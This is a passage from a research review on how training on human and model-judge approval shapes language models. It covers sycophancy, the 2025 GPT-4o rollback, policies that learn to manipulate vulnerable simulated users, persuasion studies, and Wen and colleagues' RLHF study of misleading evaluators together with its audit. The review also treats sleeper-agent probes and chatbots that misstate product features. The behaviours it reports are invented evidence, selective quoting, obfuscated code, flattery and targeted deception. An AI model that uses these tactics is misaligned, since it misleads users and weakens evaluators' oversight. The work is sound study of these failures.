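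*Flattery* tested a remedy that added training pairs in which the annotators' preferred answer beat an artificially exaggerated version of the rejected one. The reward models' conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. But conflict rose for structure (from 12.6% to 17.3%) and for sycophancy (from 40.6% to 44.4%). The original reward models had not favoured these two features more than people did, so the extra training overcorrected.

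### Confident tone

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. The researchers gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the answers, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive the answers sounded. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rate.

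Crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. A cautious tone led them to report more factual errors than in ordinary answers, even though the researchers found fewer, partly because cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims. Overall quality ratings also rose with assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68. In a separate experiment, factual errors lowered these ratings much less than refusals to answer did.

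These results only show what raters like, because the differences in tone came from prompting rather than training. To study the effect of training, Hosking and colleagues compared Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, with Command 52B, which Cohere fine-tuned on preference scores without RLHF. At the same rated quality, Llama's answers were more assertive. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and the two models also differ in developer, size and training data. They did not measure whether raters make more mistakes when judging models trained with RLHF, which Wen and colleagues tested directly.

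### Agreement

A sycophantic model seeks approval in unwanted ways, typically by agreeing with the user when it shouldn't. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause in HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs for 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and fitted a statistical model to predict the crowdworkers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. But the crowdworkers also favored truthful responses, and no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

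"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" gives mixed evidence on whether optimizing for approval amplifies sycophancy. Optimizing answers against the reward model used for Anthropic's Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others. The same reward model became less sycophantic when it was shown a dialogue in which the user explicitly asks for truthful answers, and best-of-n selection with this version gave more truthful answers than selection with the ordinary one. That result is fairly clean, because only the prompt differed. The paper's best-known finding, that five commercial assistants all behaved sycophantically, is weaker evidence about training, since it doesn't compare them with versions trained without human feedback.

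Agreement is often appropriate, so counting agreeable answers can't separate flattery from a correct "yes". *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a model to grade both the validity of the user's claim and how far each answer agreed with it. The grader matched the majority verdict of human labellers on 92% of 299 test items. The paper applied this grading to HH-RLHF and two other datasets: Chatbot Arena, where users of an open platform vote between two models' replies, and Community Alignment, where annotators in five countries choose among four replies. The figures below give, in percentage points, the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one.

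| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the dataset Sharma and colleagues analysed, the preference for agreement is clear when a factual claim is valid and small when a moral claim is invalid. This weakens the simple explanation that annotators reward flattery. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model trained on many cases of correct agreement could still learn a general link between agreement and reward.

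Whether the next stage amplifies the preference seems to depend on the kind of judge. In the *Flattery* experiment, people chose the sycophantic version of an answer about half the time, the reward models somewhat less often, and the commercial model judges roughly 75–85% of the time. Bhattacharjee and her co-authors also trained a small Llama model with GRPO against model judges. When the judges' grading criteria emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony, the trained model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the criteria suppressed those values. The researchers had selected values likely to have this effect; among randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The experiment shows that such amplification can happen with model judges, but not that it is typical or that it happens with human judges.

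### When style does accompany quality

Raters may be right to like these features. Longer answers often contain more information, and people who know a subject tend to write about it with confidence. Hosking and his co-authors concede that they can't tell whether assertive answers are better or whether better answers merely seem assertive. In their expert checks, answers written in more complex language had fewer factual errors. Singhal and colleagues accept that optimizing for length may be legitimate if it makes answers more informative.

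Controls for style support part of this reply. People still prefer lists when the content stays roughly the same, so the preference isn't just a side effect of better content. For the five features together, however, people on average disliked the exaggerated versions, which suggests that more of a feature isn't better in itself. The expert error checks, a different kind of control, show that a confident tone makes readers miss real mistakes, even if confidence is a reasonable clue in general.

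A feature such as length can be a good clue to quality in ordinary writing but a bad target for training, because a policy rewarded for length can add words without adding information. Reward models seem to rely on length more than they have to. On WebGPT, rewards had a correlation of 0.72 with length, and the reward model predicted human choices correctly 61.5% of the time. Balancing the training data so that longer answers did not win more often removed the correlation, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance. Another of Singhal's interventions, augmenting the training data, reduced the correlation to 0.35 with no loss of accuracy. Together, these results suggest that the data contained other useful signals that ordinary training underused, although the balancing result alone would suggest that the reward model had learned little except length.

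### Users rating their own conversations

In the table above, the preference for agreement with an invalid claim is largest in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on replies to their own prompts. The datasets also differ in other ways, such as the models compared and the topics discussed, but an episode at OpenAI also suggests that user ratings can favour agreement.

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and started withdrawing it four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

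OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, changed the use of memory and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

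A modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose, as an invented example, that a reply that corrects the user scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on predicted user ratings, while a reply that agrees scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the correction scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the agreeable reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. The order flips when the weight on user ratings passes one third.

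OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the "overly supportive but disingenuous" replies to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a regular part of how OpenAI teaches its models, so this was probably not the first use of such ratings. Neither account gives measurements or compares versions trained with and without the new signal, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The episode is therefore good evidence that an update made a deployed model more sycophantic, but only suggestive evidence that user ratings were the cause.

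The tests before launch missed the problem because they had the same weakness as the training signal. OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small number of users given the new version seemed to like it. But these tests relied partly on thumbs ratings and users' preferences between replies, much the same kind of approval that the new signal rewarded. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed this against the positive results from users and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

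The company first changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation, and then restored the previous version of the model over about 24 hours. It added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to treating problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned a testing phase for volunteers and said it would give long-term satisfaction heavy weight when using feedback. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period should help with advice that turns out badly, but it will help less with false beliefs that users never discover.

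In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) simulated what stronger optimization on user ratings might do. They used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users, in settings meant to resemble practical use. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

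Averages can easily hide this pattern. If a policy moves 5 nats from its starting point in 2% of conversations and doesn't move in the rest, its average KL distance is 0.1 nats. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain about 20 with vulnerable users. Williams and Carroll are also wary of the obvious remedies, further safety training and model judges that filter out problematic outputs. Their users are simulated, so the experiment shows what a policy can learn from exploitable feedback, but not how common such feedback is among real users.

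### Audiences and the accuracy of persuasive claims

Current AI systems are good at persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title by comparing AI with groups that include elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The largest body of evidence on what happens to accuracy comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Its three experiments included 76,977 UK adults. Those in the treatment groups discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to change their minds. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a percentage scale before and after. The persuasive effect is the difference in final opinion between the treatment groups and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

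The researchers also used a language model with web search to rate 466,769 of the models' factual claims from 0 to 100, and counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. These ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims counted as accurate.

Hackenburg's team tried two ways of training for persuasion on open Llama models. They fine-tuned a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. They also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, and used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This second method is best-of-n selection, so the underlying policy does not change. Choosing the best of 12 is fairly mild optimization, a shift of about 1.6 nats per reply by the formula from Gao and colleagues. The table compares these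 methods with a change of prompt and a change of model version.

| What changed | Persuasive effect (points) | Accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Training: reward model selects replies (Llama 3.1) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training: imitation of persuasive conversations (Llama 3.1) | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
| Developer's training: GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
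| Prompting: instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.29 on average | −16 for GPT-4o of March 2025 |

Training on the audience's response lowered accuracy only slightly. A prompt caused a much larger drop, from 78% of claims accurate to 62%. The two versions of GPT-4o differ in training that OpenAI has not disclosed, and there is no evidence that this training was aimed at persuasion, so we can't infer the effect of rewarding persuasion by comparing them. With commercial models, using the reward model to select responses increased persuasion by only 0.63 points on average.

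The data mostly suggest that people are persuaded by the number of factual claims, not by false claims in particular. Persuasion rose by about 0.30 points for each additional claim in a conversation, and inaccuracy also rose with the number of claims. The March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation under the facts-and-evidence prompt, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. After adjusting for the total number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that inaccurate ones were associated with more persuasion. When they told one model to use fabricated information, its claims became less accurate, but it did not become significantly more persuasive.

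On this reading, the audience rewards a lot of apparent evidence and fails to penalise the errors in it. This can still produce a lot of misinformation. The team estimates that conversations under the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training contain 22.1 claims each, of which 29.7%, or between six and seven, are inaccurate. An average conversation contains about one inaccurate claim.

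El and Zou (2025) changed the policy itself in *Moloch's Bargain*. They had two models with about 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, write sales pitches for products, campaign messages for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. An audience of 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, read two competing messages and each chose one. The audience saw only the messages, not the product description, biography or article behind them, so it had no direct way to notice an invented detail. One method fine-tuned the model on the message that most of the audience preferred. The other, called text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

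GPT-4o then checked the messages for problems. These are the percentages flagged before training and after training with text feedback:

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populism in campaign messages | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
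| Unsafe encouragement in social media posts | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

The paper's abstract reports these changes as relative increases, which makes some of them sound larger than they are. The "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60%. With 1,024 products in the evaluation set, that is about three or four more deceptive pitches, a difference chance could easily produce. The 188.6% rise in social media disinformation is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79%, which is too large to attribute to chance in a sample of that size. Llama is the exception, since its disinformation rate fell while its posts became more popular with the audience.

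Nine of the ten comparisons in the table show an increase, and the problems appeared despite explicit instructions to stay truthful. That consistency is better evidence than most of the individual figures. El and Zou compared the same models before and after training, so these changes are more clearly due to training than the large accuracy losses in the political experiments, which came mainly from prompts and undisclosed differences between models.

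Like the simulated audience, real people somewhat preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 paired comparisons (56.2%). As in the political conversations, misrepresentation can explain only a small part of that advantage, because the probe flagged only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches. Even if every flagged pitch had won its comparison, and would otherwise have won half the time, misrepresentation would add 1.3 points to the win rate.

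## Whether such training makes people approve more wrong answers

Preferring long, confident or agreeable answers does not necessarily make people worse at telling right from wrong answers. To test whether training has this effect, researchers need tasks with known answers and people who judge a policy's outputs from before and after training. Wen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. Their evaluators accepted many more wrong outputs after training. A later audit of the code found that on one of the two tasks the policy usually saw too little text to work out the answer, so the cause of the result is in dispute.

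### Tasks, rewards and evaluators

The first task was question answering with QuALITY, a dataset of passages that average about 5,000 tokens. Three to five people with no time limit had determined the right answer to each question. Wen and colleagues kept that answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the policy had to choose between them and argue for its choice. The second task was programming with APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

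The starting policies were two small models that had learned by imitation, Llama 2 7B from 531 answers with arguments and DeepSeek-Coder 7B from 2,148 reference programs. The researchers then trained them with PPO on one of three rewards.

The question-answering experiment used two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on 8,525 human judgments of answers and their accompanying arguments, collected without a time limit in an earlier experiment on debate. The general one was trained on 38,716 user votes from Chatbot Arena.

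For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they used a stand-in that imitated how people test code. In a pilot study, evaluators had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The researchers therefore set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two simplest APPS tests for its problem and 0 otherwise, where the simplest tests were those that the starting policy's programs passed most often. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as one evaluator's verdicts did with another's (0.63), and more strongly than true correctness did (0.49). But it was an exact check, and no person's judgement of any program entered the training.

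The team recruited 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork to judge the question-answering outputs. All were native English speakers, and most were teachers, writers, editors or students. To judge the programming outputs, it recruited 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering who had experience with Python. The team had first hired 45 people for question answering and 20 for programming, but dropped those who did badly in a trial round, for example by agreeing blindly with the model or writing careless tests. The remaining evaluators were therefore, if anything, harder to fool than the original group.

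For question answering, evaluators had three minutes per item, with the passage in front of them. A 5,000-token passage is roughly 3,700 words, so few people could have read it all in that time. For programming, they had ten minutes and could run the code on inputs they chose. They rated their confidence that the output was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Anything above 50% counted as approval, so "unsure" (50%) counted as rejection. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts than for wrong ones. None of them saw the same question twice or knew which policy had written an output.

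### Approval rose mostly for wrong outputs

Each comparison covered 250 questions. Accuracy barely moved in any of the three settings, but the evaluators' verdicts changed a good deal:

| Setting | Change in approval rate (points) | Share of verdicts that were wrong | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
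| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the model was trained against the task-specific reward model, evaluators choosing between two answers were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than random guessing.

It is possible to work out from these figures where the extra approval went. An output that is wrong and approved adds to both the approval rate and the error rate. Adding the two rates and subtracting accuracy therefore counts each such output twice and leaves nothing else:

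share of outputs that are wrong and approved = (approval rate + error rate − accuracy) / 2

If accuracy stayed exactly constant, the share of outputs that were wrong but approved rose by about 11 points with the task-specific reward model, 8 points with the general one and 14 points in programming. The share that were right and approved changed by about −5, +1 and 0 points, respectively. So nearly all of the added approval went to wrong outputs, and clearer presentation of right answers can't explain it.

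Under the sampling plan, each false positive rate is based on about 100 questions that the policy got wrong both times. With that many questions, a rise of 18 to 24 points is unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were chosen. The researchers also checked whether a few gullible evaluators were responsible. The error rate went up for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming. The increase was clearly significant on question answering (p = 0.003 in both settings) but borderline in programming (p = 0.049), which had only ten evaluators. These tests account for variation between evaluators but not between training runs, so another run might have turned out differently.

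Lack of effort doesn't explain the errors either. Question-answering evaluators used their full three minutes for both policies. Programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. With the trained policy, many more question-answering evaluators became completely certain of a wrong answer. Programming evaluators mostly shifted towards 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard.

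The finding is more surprising than ordinary over-optimization of a reward model because the evaluators had no part in the training. A policy can raise a reward model's score with text that anyone would recognise as bad. Here, whatever the policy had learned from a reward model or from two unit tests also led people to approve more wrong answers.

### How the outputs became harder to check

Wen and his co-authors read the outputs alongside the evaluators' written reasons. On question answering, both the starting policy and the trained one invented evidence, but the starting policy's was often irrelevant or nonsensical, and evaluators noticed. One question was about redirecting funds towards open access journals, and both policies wrongly answered that publishers would end up with more money. The starting policy argued in generalities, while the trained policy produced what looked like quotations,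 with named researchers and precise sums for the benefit to the British and American economies. The evaluator cited these statistics as the reason for agreeing.

The trained policy also quoted genuine fragments of the passage selectively, which is hard to catch even for someone who looks them up. Its arguments were also more consistent. The starting policy sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which made the error easier to notice. Any false causal steps in the trained policy's reasoning were usually subtler than the starting policy's.

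On programming, the evaluators wrote three to five tests for a typical program. Wrong programs from the starting policy tended to fail the first test, while wrong programs from the trained policy could pass all of them, although the policy had no access to these tests. A program could pass them without being closer to correct. In one case, the trained policy's program fooled the evaluator despite passing only 26.8% of the full APPS tests, while the starting policy's program passed 58.3% but did not fool the evaluator.

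The code became harder to read after training. Among the wrong programs, those from the trained policy had fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job) and higher cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through a program. Evaluators could find the fault in a well-divided program by reading it. When nested loops and conditions were in one block, they resorted to writing tests, which the trained policy's programs tended to pass.

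Evaluators also tended to look first for code that might crash on unusual inputs, such as a reference to an item before the start of a list. The trained policy made fewer such mistakes, which is an improvement in itself, but this also removed the clue that evaluators relied on to find the other faults.

The researchers measured helper functions and complexity across programs, but the rest of this account is based on individual cases they chose to illustrate the pattern. The account explains how the false positive rate could rise, but not how much each change contributed.

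### A control trained on correctness, and a failed detector

Reinforcement learning might make outputs more polished, and so more convincing, whatever it rewards. To test this, Wen and colleagues trained additional policies on true correctness. They rewarded the question-answering policy only for choosing the right answer and the programming policy only for passing every APPS test. Evaluators then judged outputs for 160 of the 250 questions. Accuracy rose, which also showed that the training code could improve it. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than under the flawed rewards.

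In question answering, this control is imperfect. Training didn't reward the arguments, so they stayed unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "unsure", which counts as a rejection. One would expect fewer false positives from a policy that argues badly. The programming control is more informative because the two programming policies differed in little besides how many tests they had to pass. When the reward used the full set of tests, evaluators became more confident in their verdicts, and their confidence matched correctness better.

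The researchers also tried to detect wrong outputs with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Earlier work at Anthropic had used one on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. That probe needed only two training examples, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered with yes and with no. The difference between the activations for the two answers gave a direction, and the position of a new output along that direction gave its score. The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3% on the sleeper agent. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random bad output above a random good one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

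Wen and his co-authors strengthened the probe with a small neural network and searched over layers and training settings. It still worked well on the sleeper agent, but it did little better than guessing on their own trained policies. This may be because the sleeper agent has two modes of behaviour and a trigger that switches between them, so its activations contain something for the probe to find. A policy that writes wrong programs because they were rewarded for passing two tests may have no internal sign that the program is wrong. The probe's failure doesn't prove that no such sign exists, but it is a reason not to test detectors only on models deliberately built to misbehave.

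### What the audit found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll wanted to extend the experiment to feedback from AI judges. Carroll had earlier worked with Williams on the simulated-user study of manipulation, so he was not hostile to the conclusion. They noticed something odd when they reran the original code, and their investigation became *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in the ICLR 2026 blog track.

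The auditors' trained policies each gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of answers. The starting policy that the original team had released answered B 88.5% of the time. The auditors traced this to the code, which cut each story from an average of about 5,000 tokens to 482 before passing it to the policy. Some shortening was unavoidable because Llama 2 can't take in more than 4,096 tokens, but the code's limit was less than an eighth of that.

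Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o each story in full and in its shortened form, and asked whether the short version still settled the question. GPT-4o answered no for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. It can make mistakes, but these estimates are unlikely to be far off, because with the full story it chose the right answer for 95% of the training questions and 92% of the validation questions.

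The flat accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the reward favoured persuasion over correctness, because accuracy had almost no room to rise. A policy that answered the remaining 11.4% of the training questions perfectly and guessed the rest would be right about 56% of the time (0.114 + 0.886 / 2). The original policy's accuracy went from about 52% to 50% with the general reward model.

During training, the policy saw part of the story, but neither reward model judging it saw any. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the policy's answer with its argument. The task-specific reward model had also learned from examples without the story. A judge that can't see the story can't tell a real quotation from an invented one, so the policy wasn't penalized for inventing evidence. The evaluators had the whole passage. Chandna and his co-authors object that the original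 paper mentions none of this. An appendix does list the reward model's inputs without a passage, but it lists the policy's inputs the same way even though the policy received part of the story, so readers could hardly have inferred that the reward models saw none of it.

The programming task was less affected. The code limited both the problem descriptions and the policy's programs to 384 tokens, which cut off roughly 30 to 35% of the descriptions. The auditors suggest that the limit on programs may have pushed the policy towards dense code, which would explain part of the loss of readability even if the policy gained nothing by confusing people. They have not tested this, and would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect.

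### Repairing the question-answering setup

Chandna and his co-authors first reproduced the original pattern with the general reward model, in which the training reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both the policy and the reward model the complete stories, which required Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model that accepts longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering instead of afterwards, and rewrote the reward model's prompt. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the training reward.

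A training curve in the audit's appendix starts lower, rising from 36% to 70%. Guessing between two options should be right half the time, so the low start probably reflects answers that ran out of tokens before reaching a conclusion, which happened often early in training. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the policy learning to finish its answers. Still, an accuracy above 70% is far better than guessing, so a reward model trained on general human preferences can favour correct answers when both it and the policy have the text.

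The repaired judge's new prompts also describe a system that compares each quotation with the story and labels it verified or unverified, and they tell the judge not to trust unverified ones. Invented quotations were among the main things that had fooled people in the original study. Because the rerun added this partial exact check as well as restoring the missing information, the 72% may overstate what the stories alone would achieve.

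To separate the causes, the auditors ran an ablation, a rerun that undoes one change and keeps the others. They kept Llama 3.1 and the new prompts but again shortened the policy's stories and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the complete stories clearly caused most of the gain. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return.

That second result is hard to reconcile with the auditors' claim that the missing text alone caused the reward hacking. If it had, removing the text again should have brought the reward hacking back. The older model or the older prompts must have contributed. Chandna and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which, and argue that either answer would show the original finding to be fragile. Nobody has run the older model with complete stories, because most of them wouldn't fit.

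The auditors' criterion is also narrower than the original claim. They count reward hacking only when accuracy falls, and in the original study it fell by about two points, from just above chance to chance. Wen and his co-authors claimed that people's approval rises while correctness stays flat. A run in which the reward climbs while accuracy stays near 50% would fit that claim, but the auditors would not count it as reward hacking.

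The audit's biggest gap is its lack of human evaluators. The auditors also didn't rerun the task-specific or the programming setting because, they say, each run took eight A100 processors about three days and their academic budget was tight. They argue that a policy must exploit its reward model before it can exploit people, so a policy that no longer exploits the reward model is unlikely to exploit people. That is reasonable for the policy as a whole, but 28% of the repaired policy's answers were still wrong, and no one knows whether people would find those more convincing than the wrong answers from before training.

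Training could make people accept a larger share of wrong answers and still reduce the total number they accept. For example, the false positive rate might rise from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original experiment, while accuracy rises from 49% to 72%. Before training, 51% of answers would be wrong and people would accept 46.7% of those, or 24% of all answers. After training, 28% would be wrong and people would accept 70.2% of those, or 20% of all answers. People would accept fewer errors because they would see fewer, even though they would be much worse at spotting them.

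### The authors' reply and what remains of each result

The original researchers replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They called the experiment a model organism, a deliberately constructed example of a failure that others can study. They had not prompted or fine-tuned the policies to deceive anyone, or explicitly rewarded deception. They defended the missing stories by arguing that people with limited time can't check long texts either, so a reward model without the text imitates a realistic judge. They defended the shortened stories by saying that common training software routinely truncates text, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it.

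They are right that no one intended the deception. But the original paper presented the deception as something that "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices", and contrasted its work with experiments whose rewards were designed to be hacked. An experiment with deliberately flawed reward models supports a weaker claim.

The comparison with hurried people is also weak. The study's evaluators had three minutes with the story, whereas the reward model was given none of it. According to the first author, the setup followed earlier debate experiments in which human judges didn't see the full story either. Chandna and colleagues respond that those judges had other help, including a tool that certified genuine quotations. Limits on the judge also don't explain why the policy's copy of the story ended after 482 tokens. The point that truncation is common works better as a reason to care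 about the result, because a developer could make the same mistake without noticing.

Nobody has disputed the human data. With the general reward model, people who had the passage accepted more of the trained policy's wrong answers. These data support the claim that, if the policy mostly can't know the answer and the judge can't check it, training produces arguments that mislead even people with better information than the judge. Those conditions can also arise without buggy code, since users regularly ask questions that a model can't answer and no rater could easily verify. The experiment gives no estimate of the effect in an ordinary RLHF pipeline, but the partial rerun gives reason to expect a smaller one.

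The same applies to the task-specific reward model, which no one has tried to fix. Its problem is more serious because it never saw a story, even during its own training, so it could not learn what a well-supported answer looks like. The evaluators' error rate rose most in this setting, from 42.9% to 58.5%, but this result is the weakest evidence about normal training.

The programming result holds up best. About two thirds of the problem descriptions were complete, and the starting policy's accuracy of roughly 35% left plenty of room to improve. The control policy, trained on the full set of tests, presumably worked under the same token limits but misled evaluators much less. If the limits alone had caused the misleading programs, that policy should have written them too. The programming setting can't provide evidence about learned human approval, because its reward was a pair of tests.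 It shows that a policy trained to pass a few easy checks also gets past people who use easy checks of their own. How closely that resembles persuading a judge depends on where one draws the line between a judge and a test that wrong programs can pass.

### Later studies with people

A later experiment on shopping advice avoids the problem of missing information in the QuALITY result. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot that always sees the true features and prices of three products. The customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but has to ask the chatbot which products meet it. The chatbot can therefore always tell the truth, but the customer can't check its answers until after the purchase.

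One version of the chatbot trained on ratings given right after the conversation, and another trained on hindsight ratings, given after the customer had learned whether the product met the requirement. In both cases, a larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customers who gave the ratings. In simulations with Llama 2 7B, training on immediate ratings steadily raised satisfaction while the true value of the customers' purchases fell sharply. One chatbot trained this way told a customer that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

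The researchers then had 200 people, recruited online, shop with the help of two versions of Llama 3 8B, both trained with DPO (direct preference optimization), which learns from preferences without a separate reward model. Everyone rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned what they had actually bought and rated the chatbot again. In the table below, true utility is −1 for a product that fails the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, with the cheapest scoring highest.

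| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People initially liked the two chatbots about equally, although one of them left the average customer worse off than buying nothing. Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between immediate ratings and true utility for that chatbot, but a clear correlation for the other, honest chatbot. A developer who looked only at immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

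This is good evidence that training on immediate approval can produce a policy that misleads real people about facts available to it. However, it doesn't fully replicate the earlier study. The participants compared two training methods, so the human data don't show how people would have fared with the untrained model. The training feedback came from a simulated customer. The participants also had no source but the chatbot when choosing products, so they could be misled simply because they couldn't check what it said. An evaluator who has the passage or the code is in an easier position. Hindsight feedback fits this explanation because it gives the rater information that the policy's words can't influence.

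*Machine Bullshit* (2025) uses the same measure of utility to compare the harm from different misleading tactics in such a marketplace. Before RLHF, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with selected truths) were about equally harmful. After RLHF, the harm from paltering had nearly doubled, making it the most harmful tactic, while vague "weasel words" had become less misleading. The selective quotation in Wen's question-answering outputs is similar to paltering, and a tool for verifying quotations would not catch it.

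How a policy presents its answer also matters. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) ran a user study in which people judged AI answers that came with different kinds of explanation. It measured "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. This share can rise much less than the false positive rate. In the invented example of 100 answers at the start, false trust would rise from 33% to 47% while the false positive rate rises from 40% to 70%. In the study, explanations that only supported the answer produced very high false trust, while those that gave points for and against produced the lowest of any condition.

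The QuALITY experiment required the policy to defend its choice, so every output was a one-sided argument. This may partly explain why evaluators already accepted 41 to 47% of the wrong answers before any reinforcement learning. Asking the policy to also argue against its answer might lower that starting rate, although a policy trained on approval could learn to write weak objections.

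## Model judges that compare an answer with a reference solution

The people in these studies had to judge answers without a reference solution. Comparing an answer with a reference should be much easier, and language models usually do it well. But they also accept some responses that contain no answer, and a policy trained against such a judge can learn to write almost nothing but those responses.

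### Why rules reject correct answers

The precision of a rule-based checker is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and its recall is the share of correct answers that it accepts. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured both on four sets of maths problems that developers use for reinforcement learning. To determine which answers were correct, they used GPT-4o to compare each one with the reference, and its verdicts closely matched those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000.

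Three widely used checkers all averaged more than 99% precision on answers from a strong reasoning model. Recall averaged 86% for the simplest, which mostly compares strings, and 92–93% for the two that can also interpret mathematical notation. Recall was 78–88% on the hardest of the four problem sets and 35–58% on a set of general science questions.

For example, the rules rejected 45° where the reference was π/4, and a product written out in full where the reference used the symbol for a binomial coefficient. Programmers can add rules for such cases, but there are many, and some depend on the question. Recall also fell as the answering model got stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to harder problems, which only strong models solve and whose answers the rules misjudge more often.

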